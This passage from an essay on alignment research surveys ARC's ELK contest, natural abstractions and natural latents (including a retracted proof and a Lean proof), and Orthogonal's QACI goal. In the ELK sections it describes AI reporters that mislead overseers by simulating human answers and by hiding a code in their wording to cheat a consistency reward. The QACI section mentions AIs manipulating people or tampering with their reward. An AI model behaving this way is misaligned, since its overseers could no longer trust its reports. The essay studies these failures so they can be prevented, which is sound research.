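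The breaker now supposes that the predictor stores what it has worked out as a list of sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, so two states that differ in little else may also be just 0.1 apart. If one state describes a safe diamond and the other a perfectly hidden theft, the translator's answer has to go from 0.99 to 0.01, which gives it a penalty of 9.8. Both videos show a diamond, so the simulator answers 0.99 twice and gets no penalty, which means the penalty now favours the wrong reporter.

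A builder could try to fix the proposal by making the predictor represent the world more smoothly. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that a smooth representation always exists. It adds that the properties one might use to enforce smoothness can also change abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where the ball is a few seconds later. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoided these problems. This doesn't prove that real neural networks store facts as sentences, but the proposal offers no guarantee until someone rules out networks that do.

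### What a prize certified

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one entry in six won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800.

A prize meant that ARC thought the proposal dealt with every counterexample on the list, so refuting it would require a new one. It did not mean that the proposal solved ELK. ARC described several families of winning proposals and gave a counterexample to each, but it was not sure that its counterexample to schemes that compress the predictor's state was computationally feasible.

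The most popular family of proposals rewards a reporter if its answers are useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. The hope is that true answers carry more useful information than simulated human opinions. But a reporter can cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words, with one phrasing of "yes" standing for one fact and a different phrasing for another. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so entries that failed this way got only an honourable mention.

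Better entries stripped out the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To break these entries, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world and awarded prizes to the entries that required it. Contestants could exclude questions about the moon, but the video of a suspected break-in leaves many other details unsettled.

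The rules offered $50,000 for a proposal that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea. Nobody won that much. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that ARC had not seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

Failing to win was weaker evidence. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. It also warned that many entries that did not win a prize contained interesting ideas.

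### Who won

The number of outsiders among the winners is unknown, because ARC published the winners' names without their employers and gave no count. Several winners were well established in the field. Abram Demski worked at MIRI, and Ramana Kumar was a co-author of the HOL paper that had impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers. Carl Shulman had commented on ARC's own report before publication.

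The backgrounds of others are harder to identify. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $10,000 for proposals from "P", who asked to remain anonymous. Another award recipient had spent about a month on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research appears. These cases show that a contestant could win without a public reputation, but not how often this happened.

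Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers whom ARC might hire. At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky entered the contest himself and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on it. ARC would have paid him $15,000 if board members had been eligible. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another, and by 2026 he was ARC's vice-president of research. Recruitment also helps explain why ARC paid for ideas it had already considered. An entrant who had independently found one of them and seen why the easy versions fail might be worth hiring.

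### The cost of judging

Open Philanthropy had needed a dozen reviewers and advisers to assess five results. ARC, which had two researchers at the start of the contest, reviewed 197 proposals, largely because it could often answer a whole family of proposals with one counterexample. Its results covered about 90 per cent of the entries this way.

Contestants could also test their own ideas against the published list before submitting them, which presumably kept many weak proposals from being entered. Readers can check the verdicts too. Anyone who follows the example of the stored sentences can see why the continuity penalty fails, without knowing who Sam Marks is or trusting ARC's opinion of him.

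The method takes work that the number of entries does not reflect. Christiano and his co-authors first had to write a long report that explained the problem and worked through the failures they knew of. Contestants also had to specify their proposals well enough to test, so ARC asked for descriptions that it could implement without guessing what the contestant meant.

ARC was also both breaker and judge. In the game, a builder can reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent, but most contestants had little chance to do so before ARC decided. The counterexamples were informal arguments and could contain mistakes. Christiano and colleagues compare them to informal proofs that a mathematician expects to be able to make precise if asked. That is a reasonable way to work, but it means that an ARC counterexample deserves the same scrutiny as the proposal it is supposed to defeat.

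### Worst cases and typical cases

A more basic objection is that this test rejects methods that would work in practice. Some contestants proposed penalising any reporter whose internal workings would help another model predict human behaviour, since a human simulator must contain such workings. ARC's counterexample was a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that no other model could use its parts. Such a program may well be possible, but ARC did not show that ordinary training would ever produce one. A strategy that gave an honest reporter in 99 networks out of 100 would fail ARC's test because of the hundredth, even though an engineer with nothing better would want to use it.

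Christiano and colleagues give two main replies. The first is that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning, and leave researchers too little time to find another. A method that works in the worst case would not have this problem, however capable the systems became.

Their second reply is that the worst case may be easier to study. A researcher can invent a simple world and refute a strategy in an afternoon, while experiments on large networks are slow and give messy results. They also doubt that the simple worlds are misleading. Real networks are more complicated than Bayes nets, but they probably do some reasoning of that sort, and it would be odd if a reporter worked in the complicated case and failed in the simple one.

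The first reply is a good reason to look for a guarantee but a weaker reason to discard a method that lacks one. Christiano and his co-authors do not discard such methods, and write that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly explored and might play a part in practical attempts at alignment. A counterexample in ARC's sense refutes the claim that a strategy always works. Finding out how often it works would take experiments, which the contest did not include.

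The second reply depends on whether a worst-case solution exists. If none does, every strategy eventually fails the test, so the test can't show which ones are useful. After about nine months of work on ELK, an ARC researcher estimated the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three.

### ARC's research in 2026

ARC has since moved on to the more basic question of how to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Christiano, who had left to work on AI safety for the US government, announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was back as executive director. ARC plans to find explanations of a network's behaviour in training, use them to predict what the network will do in new situations, and then train the network to do better.

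Much of the current work concerns a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some method that works from the network's internal structure does at least as well on average over networks with random weights. A single artificial neuron gives the idea. Suppose that it outputs its input $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and that $x$ follows the standard bell curve. A calculation gives the average output exactly:

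$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x,0)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

Trying 100 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.06. For a large network, ARC carries a summary of the distribution, such as its averages and spreads, from each layer to the next.

Sampling assumes that a network's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. In ELK, a human simulator breaks that assumption because it answers every training question correctly and then gives the wrong answer about the hidden theft. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that ARC's methods are meant never to rely on this assumption.

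The same researcher acknowledges that ARC's best methods work on networks with random weights, but that training adds structure ARC does not yet know how to describe. Scrambled programs are still an obstacle, as they were in the contest, and ARC hopes to get around them by watching the structure form during training. The part of the agenda closest to ELK is an attempt to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

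Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He calls the programme a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. This makes the programme more testable than ARC's work in 2022, when a new counterexample could defeat a strategy but an experiment could not.

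The latest contest from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reflects the change. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks contestants to estimate the average output of random networks, at first with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. A program measures each entry's error within a fixed computing budget, so the main prizes don't depend on arguments about possible worlds. ARC hopes outsiders will improve on its own methods, which beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the two phases carry $150,000 in prizes, and the second closed to entries on October 17.

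Judging a method by its score takes even less work than judging it by a list of counterexamples, but a score doesn't show why the method works. One participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without any explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had set aside some of the money for explanations. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC awards $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second, at its own discretion, for the method that most improves its understanding of the problem.

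## Natural abstractions: an outside audit and a theorem that failed

ELK is hard partly because an AI model's internal concepts might look nothing like ours. If they resembled ours, finding how the SmartVault's predictor represents the diamond would be much easier. John Wentworth, who publishes mainly on LessWrong, has worked since about 2020 on a mathematical argument that different minds tend to settle on the same high-level concepts, which he calls natural abstractions.

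One of Wentworth's examples is a spinning gear. You can estimate how fast it turns by looking at any small patch of it, and the speed matters to anything nearby. You can't estimate a single atom's exact velocity from other patches, and noise soon washes out its effects. Wentworth therefore expects any mind that can't track every atom, human or AI, to keep the speed and ignore the atoms. If he is right, AI systems will have simple internal versions of many human concepts. In the luckiest case these would include human values, and developers could use a concept the AI already had to specify its goal.

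### The 2023 audit

Wentworth set out the framework piece by piece over many posts, and stated most of his definitions and proofs informally. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) tried to work out what he was claiming and how much of it he had proved. They met with him to check their understanding and showed him a draft.

They began by separating two hypotheses that readers tended to treat as one, though either could be true without the other. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn roughly the same abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions can be described mathematically as functions of information that many parts of a system carry, as every patch of the gear carries its speed.

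The auditors then split the framework into nine subclaims. Some are close to common sense, such as that our universe allows useful summaries at all. Others are bolder, such as that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A mind could in principle track any weighted mixture of the gear's speed and its temperature, which would give it an endless range of slightly different concepts, but according to this subclaim minds don't do this.

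Wentworth had sketched proofs of two theorems, and the auditors turned both into full proofs. The telephone theorem takes its name from the children's game. Suppose that players pass a yes or a no down a line, and that each player mishears it one time in a hundred. The chance that the n-th player hears the original message is

$$\frac{1 + 0.98^n}{2},$$

which is 91 per cent after 10 players, 57 per cent after 100, and almost exactly 50 per cent after 1,000. In the long run, information either gets through perfectly or disappears. Wentworth took abstractions to be the part that gets through.

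The other theorem generalises an old result in statistics. Roughly, if a short summary captures all the information that a large, loosely connected system contains about some hidden parameters, then most of the system's variables follow distributions from a simple family that includes the bell curve. Wentworth had hoped to connect this to abstractions and had mentioned a proof. He told the auditors that the proof was wrong and that he thought the theorem itself was 80 per cent likely to be false. He also told them that the proof sketch for the first theorem in one of his main posts was incorrect.

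Chan, Lang and Jenner found several gaps in the theory. One is that the telephone theorem describes only what happens at infinite distance, but people use concepts at ordinary distances. After ten whispers in a game of telephone, the message is still useful, but the theorem doesn't describe it. Similarly, the gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, even though it is irrelevant in another galaxy.

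The definitions also depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +1 or both near −1. If the variables are the two positions, you can roughly infer each from the other, so the system contains redundant information. A physicist might equally well describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance is small in both cases, so you can't infer the centre of mass from it, and the redundancy is gone.

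Another gap is that information theory ignores how hard a message is to decode. Mathematicians believe that some scrambling functions are easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. A message scrambled this way still contains all the original information, so information theory treats the two versions as equivalent. By that standard, an AI could have the same abstraction as a human in a form that no human could read.

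Finally, the theorems did not imply several of the main subclaims, including universality and discreteness. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that the information relevant far away has a summary much smaller than the system itself, but his theorems did not address the size of the summary.

The auditors agreed that whether AI systems share our concepts matters a great deal for alignment, but they doubted that this theory was the best way to find out. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks were already collecting evidence, which was mixed. Image-recognition networks often learn similar features, while networks trained on certain algebra problems learned different representations even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order. Wentworth had developed the theory to make experiments possible. In April, September and December 2021 he sounded optimistic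 about running them soon, but by March 2023 there had been no major test.

The auditors criticized Wentworth's method, saying he was too imprecise, ran few experiments and seldom discussed related academic work. He had written that he would ignore some technical subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", and for about a year and a half nobody did. The auditors' best argument for precision was that it helps critics, who can refute a formal claim with a single counterexample but have to refute every possible meaning of a vague one.

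### Wentworth's replies and Soares's review

Wentworth accepted much of this. He agreed that he had been overexcited when he called the claim about small summaries basically proven, and said he was already working on finite distances and on how minds encode their abstractions. He didn't accept the objection about variables. He argued that physical influences are local, so the natural way to divide the world is into small regions of space and time, and a description that mixes distant regions is artificial. One of the auditors answered that physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass, which is such a mixture. That answer seems right to me as far as it goes, but neither side had a theorem to settle the matter.

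He also defended his informal style. He argued that formalising an idea too early can fix the wrong definitions in place, and that he was trying to reach the truth quickly, while academic journals reward work that is easy to defend. This is a fair account of how to explore a subject, but it is less convincing for results offered to others as support for his claims. In the same exchange, Wentworth granted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. He also said that the need for a theory of abstraction would become clear only to people who had spent a long time failing at agent foundations. Like Yudkowsky's remark about simple cores, this is of little use to an outsider trying to judge the proposal.

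Nate Soares, who had answered MIRI's reviewers in 2016, posted a review of Wentworth's work later in March 2023. He had questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours. He shared the hope behind the research and had pursued something similar at MIRI, but he thought the technical results were oversold.

His clearest example concerned a side claim, that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because a market will pass up a sure gain. Imagine a market of two people, Alice and Bob. A stranger offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The stranger then offers the same deal with the roles reversed, and Bob refuses. Together, the two deals would have left each $2 better off. Soares objected that capable traders would see this and accept both. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation, but only after Soares had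 restated the abstract claim as this two-person example.

Soares then turned to a theorem about redundant information and found that it worked only for infinitely many variables. He wanted to know what it implied about a concept such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows. Physicists' equations often work well for large finite systems even when the infinite version is troublesome, but he could not get any finite version out of this theorem. This complaint was narrower than an objection to idealised assumptions in general, and in 2016 he had defended MIRI's own use of unlimited computing power. He also objected that the generalised statistical theorem assumes that a short summary exists, when the point was to explain why the world has so many short summaries. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap.

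Soares thought the audit was better than his own review, and on balance he was still enthusiastic about the research direction. One of the auditors later stood by the criticisms but was less sure that the audit had been useful, because people were discussing natural abstractions much less.

### Natural latents

By 2025 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had definitions exact enough for a counterexample to refute them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give forum profiles and personal email addresses where most papers name a university. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A natural latent over two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, is a latent $\Lambda$ that meets two conditions:

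- Mediation: for someone who knows $\Lambda$, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and writes the result on two cards. She then rolls a die for each card and writes that number on it. The cards are the two observations. They share the coin flip, and the die rolls are separate noise.

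| Possible latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin flip | Yes | Yes |
| Everything on the first card | Yes | No, because the second card doesn't show the first die |
| Nothing at all | No, because the cards still share the coin | Yes, trivially |

Only the coin flip passes both tests. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the cards, but Alice thinks in terms of the coin while Bob uses some other latent that also satisfies mediation. Bob must be able to tell from his latent how the coin landed. If he were in any doubt, reading the first card would remove it and change what he expected on the second, which mediation rules out. Alice can therefore be sure that her concept is a function of his, whatever his is.

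The converse also holds. Bob might use the whole first card or the whole second card as his latent, since both satisfy mediation. Alice's concept is a function of each card only if it is redundant. Under these assumptions, natural latents are therefore exactly the concepts guaranteed to translate.

The theorem allows for small errors. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. On average, knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's true bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

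This removes the objection about infinite limits, since two cards are enough. The other two gaps from 2023 remain. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Computing it might take impossibly long, as it does in one of the worlds on ARC's list of counterexamples.

### A $500 bounty

The definition above describes a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell started with a looser, stochastic kind, which requires only that after seeing one observation, you learn nothing more about $\Lambda$ from the other. Suppose $\Lambda$ consists of the coin flip on the cards plus a second flip that nobody wrote down. Neither card reveals the second flip, so after reading one card you learn nothing more about $\Lambda$ from the other. This $\Lambda$ is a stochastic natural latent, but it isn't deterministic,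 because you can't work out the second flip from the cards.

Here the remedy is to drop the second flip. A remedy like this always exists when the conditions hold exactly, but it is harder to find when they hold only approximately. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of a biased die rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Either batch is enough to estimate the bias to reasonable precision, but not to many decimal places. Getting a deterministic latent therefore requires rounding the bias, coarsely enough that either batch determines the latent but finely enough that the latent still accounts for everything the batches have in common.

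In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent satisfies its conditions to within an error $\epsilon$, there is a deterministic one whose error is at most a small multiple of $\epsilon$, such as $2\epsilon$ or $3\epsilon$. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, while deterministic ones are simpler to reason about, so the theorem would let researchers find a stochastic latent and then work with a deterministic one.

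Nobody claimed the bounty. In August 2025, after four months' work, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, titled *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They closed the bounty and wrote that they expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents, and readers congratulated them.

The proof had two stages. The first, called resampling, replaces the latent with a random guess at it based on $X_2$ alone. The new latent satisfies one of the redundancy conditions perfectly, and an earlier lemma was supposed to guarantee that the error on the other grew at most ninefold. The second stage adjusts the latent until no error can shrink without another growing, then merges any of its values that lead to the same predictions.

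### Where the proof broke

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty. When it closed, they worked through the published proof instead, for practice and perhaps to improve the bound. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they report finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spending several more days confirming it.

The flaw was in the resampling lemma, which Wentworth and Lorell had proved in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

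$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is the cost of making predictions with the distribution $Q$ when $P$ is the true one. KL divergence is awkward to work with because it doesn't behave like a distance. Two small divergences in a row can add up to a very large one. The proof tried to get around this in three steps.

1. Keep the latent with some small probability and otherwise replace it with a blank. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so if the lemma failed anywhere, it would also fail for some case with tiny errors. It is therefore enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.
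2. When the errors are tiny, replace the KL divergence with $2\sum_x(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)})^2$, which is twice the square of an ordinary distance.
3. Add up distances. The route from one distribution to the other has three legs, each at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ long, so the whole route is at most $3\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. Squaring this and doubling it gives $9\epsilon$.

Step 2 fails. The approximation is good only if the ratio of $P(x)$ to $Q(x)$ is close to 1, and step 1 leaves that ratio unchanged because it shrinks both by the same factor. If an event has a chance of 1 in 100 under $P$ and 1 in 10,000 under $Q$, the KL divergence is about 0.036, but the approximation gives 0.016, which is too small by a factor of 2.2. If both chances are 10,000 times smaller, the KL divergence and the approximation both become tiny, but the first is still 2.2 times the second. A larger ratio between the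 chances can make this factor as large as you like.

A bad step in a proof doesn't show that the lemma is false, since another proof might work. But Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample, in which the error grew more than tenfold. With Lorell's help they soon found cases where the error grew without limit, so no larger constant could make the lemma true.

In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, its authors responded openly to the criticism, posting updates as they checked it. At first they thought the problem with step 2 was not obviously fatal. After looking at the code they changed their minds, and they soon put the chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory" above 80 per cent. They thanked their critics and added a retraction to the top of the August proof.

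The comments also show why nobody had caught the mistake earlier. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests and attributed them to rounding errors. One critic made the same assumption and spent a full day looking for the bug in his code. The assumption was plausible because the counterexamples put almost all the probability on one outcome, and one version used probabilities as small as $10^{-91}$. The original post also included a computer search whose worst cases fitted the false bound. Settling the question required software with much more precise arithmetic, and that software also had a bug.

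The failed proof doesn't affect the translation theorem in *Natural Latents*, which came out two weeks later. That theorem uses the deterministic definition from the start and doesn't depend on the lemma.

### A partial repair and a new proof

At the end of October 2025, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a version of the lemma that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. The square root of this divergence is a true distance, so the argument that adds up the legs of a route works without step 2. The new errors are at most five times the sum of the old ones.

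The repair was partial because it changed what the lemma was about. KL divergence measures how much worse predictions get when they are made with the wrong model, and a commenter pointed out that this gives minds a reason to keep it low. Lorell had no equally good reason for the new measure and wrote that he wasn't sure whether switching was a problem. He said plainly what he had changed and kept looking for a proof of the original conjecture, so the switch counts against him less than changing a definition to escape a counterexample normally would.

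Harwood and Gillen looked for a counterexample to the conjecture itself and didn't find one. In the worst case they found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem "in the next year or two".

It took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell posted a new proof, written in the formal language Lean after about a month of experiments with AI models. It shows that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values and any latent $\Lambda$, some deterministic function $\Gamma$ of the observations satisfies

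$$I(X_1;X_2|\Gamma)+H(\Gamma|X_1)+H(\Gamma|X_2) \;\le\; C\,\big[I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2)\big].$$

Here $H(A|B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once you know $B$, and $I(A;B|D)$ is the information that $A$ and $B$ give about each other once you know $D$. The first term on each side is the mediation error, and the other two are the redundancy errors.

A variant of the cards shows how the inequality works. Suppose each card now shows only the coin flip, and the writer records it wrongly one time in a hundred, independently for each card. Let $\Lambda$ be the true flip. Its mediation error is zero and its redundancy errors are about 0.060 bits each, so the sum in brackets is 0.119. Nobody can be certain of the true flip from the cards, but $\Gamma$ can be whatever the first card shows. Then the only error is the uncertainty that remains about the first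 card after reading the second, which is 0.140 bits, so a constant of 1.2 is enough here.

Lorell's proof gave $C = 1771$, far more than the small multiple he had wanted. Readers working with AI models cut it to 698, then 517, then 96, and finally to less than 7, with the proofs checked in Lean. Others found a case that needs a constant above 2. The worst case in the earlier searches was 1.82, so numerical evidence had again made the result look better than it was, although this time the theorem was true.

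One reader would have preferred a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error could not exceed the stochastic one's. The AI model Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample that is easy to check. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin flip and $X_2$ a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Let $\Lambda$ reveal $X_1$ one time in a hundred and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 1 per cent lower than that of a latent that is always blank, and its redundancy errors total only 0.0047 bits. A deterministic latent can't reveal something one time in a hundred. If it is always blank, its mediation error is slightly higher than $\Lambda$'s. Otherwise, its redundancy errors total at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much as $\Lambda$'s. This ratio grows if $\Lambda$ reveals $X_1$ more rarely.

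### What a proof checker verifies

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a kind of specification, and a proof is an expression that has to meet it. A small program called the kernel computes what the expression proves. As *Most of a Formal Proof is Forced* describes, the kernel accepts the expression only if the result matches the stated goal. Who wrote the proof and how plausible it looks make no difference. The kernel would have rejected the 2025 proof at step 2, where Lean would have required a proof that the approximation applied.

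Until recently this kind of checking was too laborious for most researchers. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform for the project, reports that the proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long.

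That project had a leading AI company behind it, but Lorell's month of work suggests that a single researcher can now do something similar on a smaller scale. Another reader, however, had spent about two weeks trying to get a Claude model to prove the same conjecture. The model found and fixed dozens of flaws, but he gave up because he couldn't tell how much of the result was real.

This is a large change for an author without an institution, because a stranger can download the proof, run the checker, and learn whether the theorem follows from its definitions without finding a referee or trusting anyone's reputation. But the checker is software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look as if it had been checked.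 Lean's developers have fixed it, and anyone worried about an older proof can rerun it on a newer version.

A more lasting difficulty is that Lean checks the statement somebody typed, which may differ from the one they meant. Suppose Lorell had accidentally left the mediation error out of the inequality for $\Gamma$. Lean would still have accepted the theorem, but it would have been trivially true, because a blank latent has no redundancy error and would make the left-hand side zero.

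A milder version of this happened during the work on natural latents. A reader used an AI model to extend the theorem to any number of observations, and said he was happy with the formal definitions after looking them over. He then noticed that his theorem covered only latents that can be determined from all but one of the observations, whereas he had meant latents that can be determined from any single observation. The proof was correct, but the result was weaker than he intended, and he had to extend it. *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, openly labels 19 of its 804 results as proving less than the result they are named after.

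The best protection against a misstated theorem is for someone else to write the formal statement. One reader had formalised Lorell's conjecture independently, without AI help and before the proof appeared. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof also proved that version, and it passed a stricter checking program. Two people are unlikely to make the same mistake in separate formalisations, so this agreement is good evidence that the theorem proved is the one intended.

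Fermat's Last Theorem needs less protection of this kind. Its formal statement takes one line, and anyone who knows what a whole number is can see that it states the theorem correctly. In alignment, much of the difficulty lies in the definitions. Lean can't check whether "natural latent" captures what people mean by a concept, or whether a model matches the world.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a theorem is worth proving. One of the people who helped to lower the constant said he didn't think the problem was particularly important to the wider research on natural abstractions. The proof didn't offer much insight either. Lorell thought it was too ugly to write out in prose, and he wants a simpler one that people can learn from. The theorem connects two definitions of a natural latent, but finding out whether the variables inside a trained network come close to satisfying either one would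 take the sort of experiment that the auditors asked for in 2023.

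## QACI: a goal for AI written entirely in mathematics

Wentworth hoped that AI systems would share human concepts, so that developers could use one of those concepts to specify a goal. Tamsin Leake, the founder of a small research organisation, Orthogonal, thought this approach was too fragile. In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023), Leake argued that an AI's concepts may break or change as it learns, while a goal made only of mathematics would mean the same thing however capable the AI became.

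Orthogonal calls this approach formal-goal alignment, and it has two parts. The first is to write a goal that would lead to desirable actions if a reasoner with unlimited computing power pursued it. The second is to design a real AI that accepts such a goal and pursues it well enough. QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, was Orthogonal's best candidate for the goal.

### How QACI works

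QACI defines the AI's goal as whatever a chosen person would say it should be, after thinking for as long as they liked. This avoids having to write human values as a formula, which nobody knows how to do. The hard part is expressing "what this person would say" in pure mathematics. Leake builds a definition in a long dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*, in roughly these steps.

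1. Before the AI exists, someone fills a very large file, perhaps several gigabytes, with random data, and the chosen person looks at it. This file is the "question". In reality it is noise, so there is nothing to answer. If it had contained a readable question, the person would have spent about a week on it and saved a reply.
2. A mathematical expression covers every universe that a computer program could generate and picks out the places where this file occurs. The file is so long and random that almost nothing else will match it by accident.
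3. The expression swaps the file for another of the same length, which asks for a good way of scoring actions. It follows the altered universe forward and finds the reply that the person would have written.
4. The reply is itself a piece of mathematics. It can give every possible action a score between 0 and 1, or it can send a new question, with notes attached, to the same person at the start of the same week.
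5. The AI, switched on later, outputs the one action that it expects to score highest, and then halts.

Step 4 gives the person almost unlimited hypothetical time. A chain of 1,000 replies amounts to about 19 years of thought. The person can also run several chains in parallel, so that if a truck hits them in one version of the week, the other chains can continue. Leake expects the final action, which might be a command typed into a computer, to build and launch a better AI.

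The order of events is the cleverest part of the design. An AI that asks living people what they want has a reason to manipulate them into giving an easy answer. In QACI, the week comes before the AI's launch, so nothing the AI does can change the reply. If the mathematics identifies the right file, this rules out one standard failure, in which an AI tampers with its own reward.

### Finding a file in a universe

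In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson define the search in step 2 with pairs of programs. The first program in each pair splits the complete state of a universe into the file and everything else. The second puts the universe back together with a different file in place of the original.

Suppose a universe consists of the six bits 101100 and the file is 11. The first program reads the third and fourth bits. If the second program replaces them with 00, the altered universe is 100000. If the file were 10 instead, it would occur twice, at the first and second bits and at the fourth and fifth, and the programs could change either copy.

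A pair of programs gets more weight if it is simple, runs quickly, and produces an altered universe with much the same past as the original. The preference for simplicity leaves almost no weight for a program that carries its own copy of the file and could therefore "find" it anywhere, because such a program would have to be about as long as the file.

The AI's goal combines the results. In the simplest version, the score of an action $a$ is

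$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_h w(h)\sum_u P_h(u)\,u(a).$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about which universe this is and where the files are, and $w(h)$ is its weight. $P_h(u)$ is the share of the replies found under $h$ that evaluate to the scoring function $u$. Two more files, one from before the question and one from between the question and the AI's launch, help identify the place and time. Leake and Persson suggest filling them with data such as a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code.

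### How complete is the specification?

Leake and Persson believed that they had filled in most of the critical details. Some of the formalism is certainly exact enough for a stranger to use, but other parts are less finished. For example, they invent a notation for weighted sums and demonstrate it on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They discard the even number, compare each of the others with 2, and split its weight equally between the smaller and the larger of the pair. The total is 0.9.

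| Part of QACI | What exists |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums; rule for locating a file | Formulas |
| Which universes are possible and how they develop | A sketch using a quantum version of a Turing machine |
| Measure of simplicity | Conditions and a suggested formula |
| Signature that marks a genuine reply | Conditions only |
| Interpreter that turns a reply into mathematics | Assumed |
| Rule for combining scoring functions | Two candidates, marked "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure" |
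| The AI | Assumed |

The signature is harder to design than its one line in the table suggests. It is a string computed from the question and the reply, meant to stop anything else from passing for a reply. People must be able to compute it easily, but it must be infeasible for the AI to compute, even with "superintelligently clever tricks". Unlike a password, the signature doesn't rely on a secret, so people's advantage would have to come from hardware. Leake and Persson suggest a signature that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to an ordinary one.

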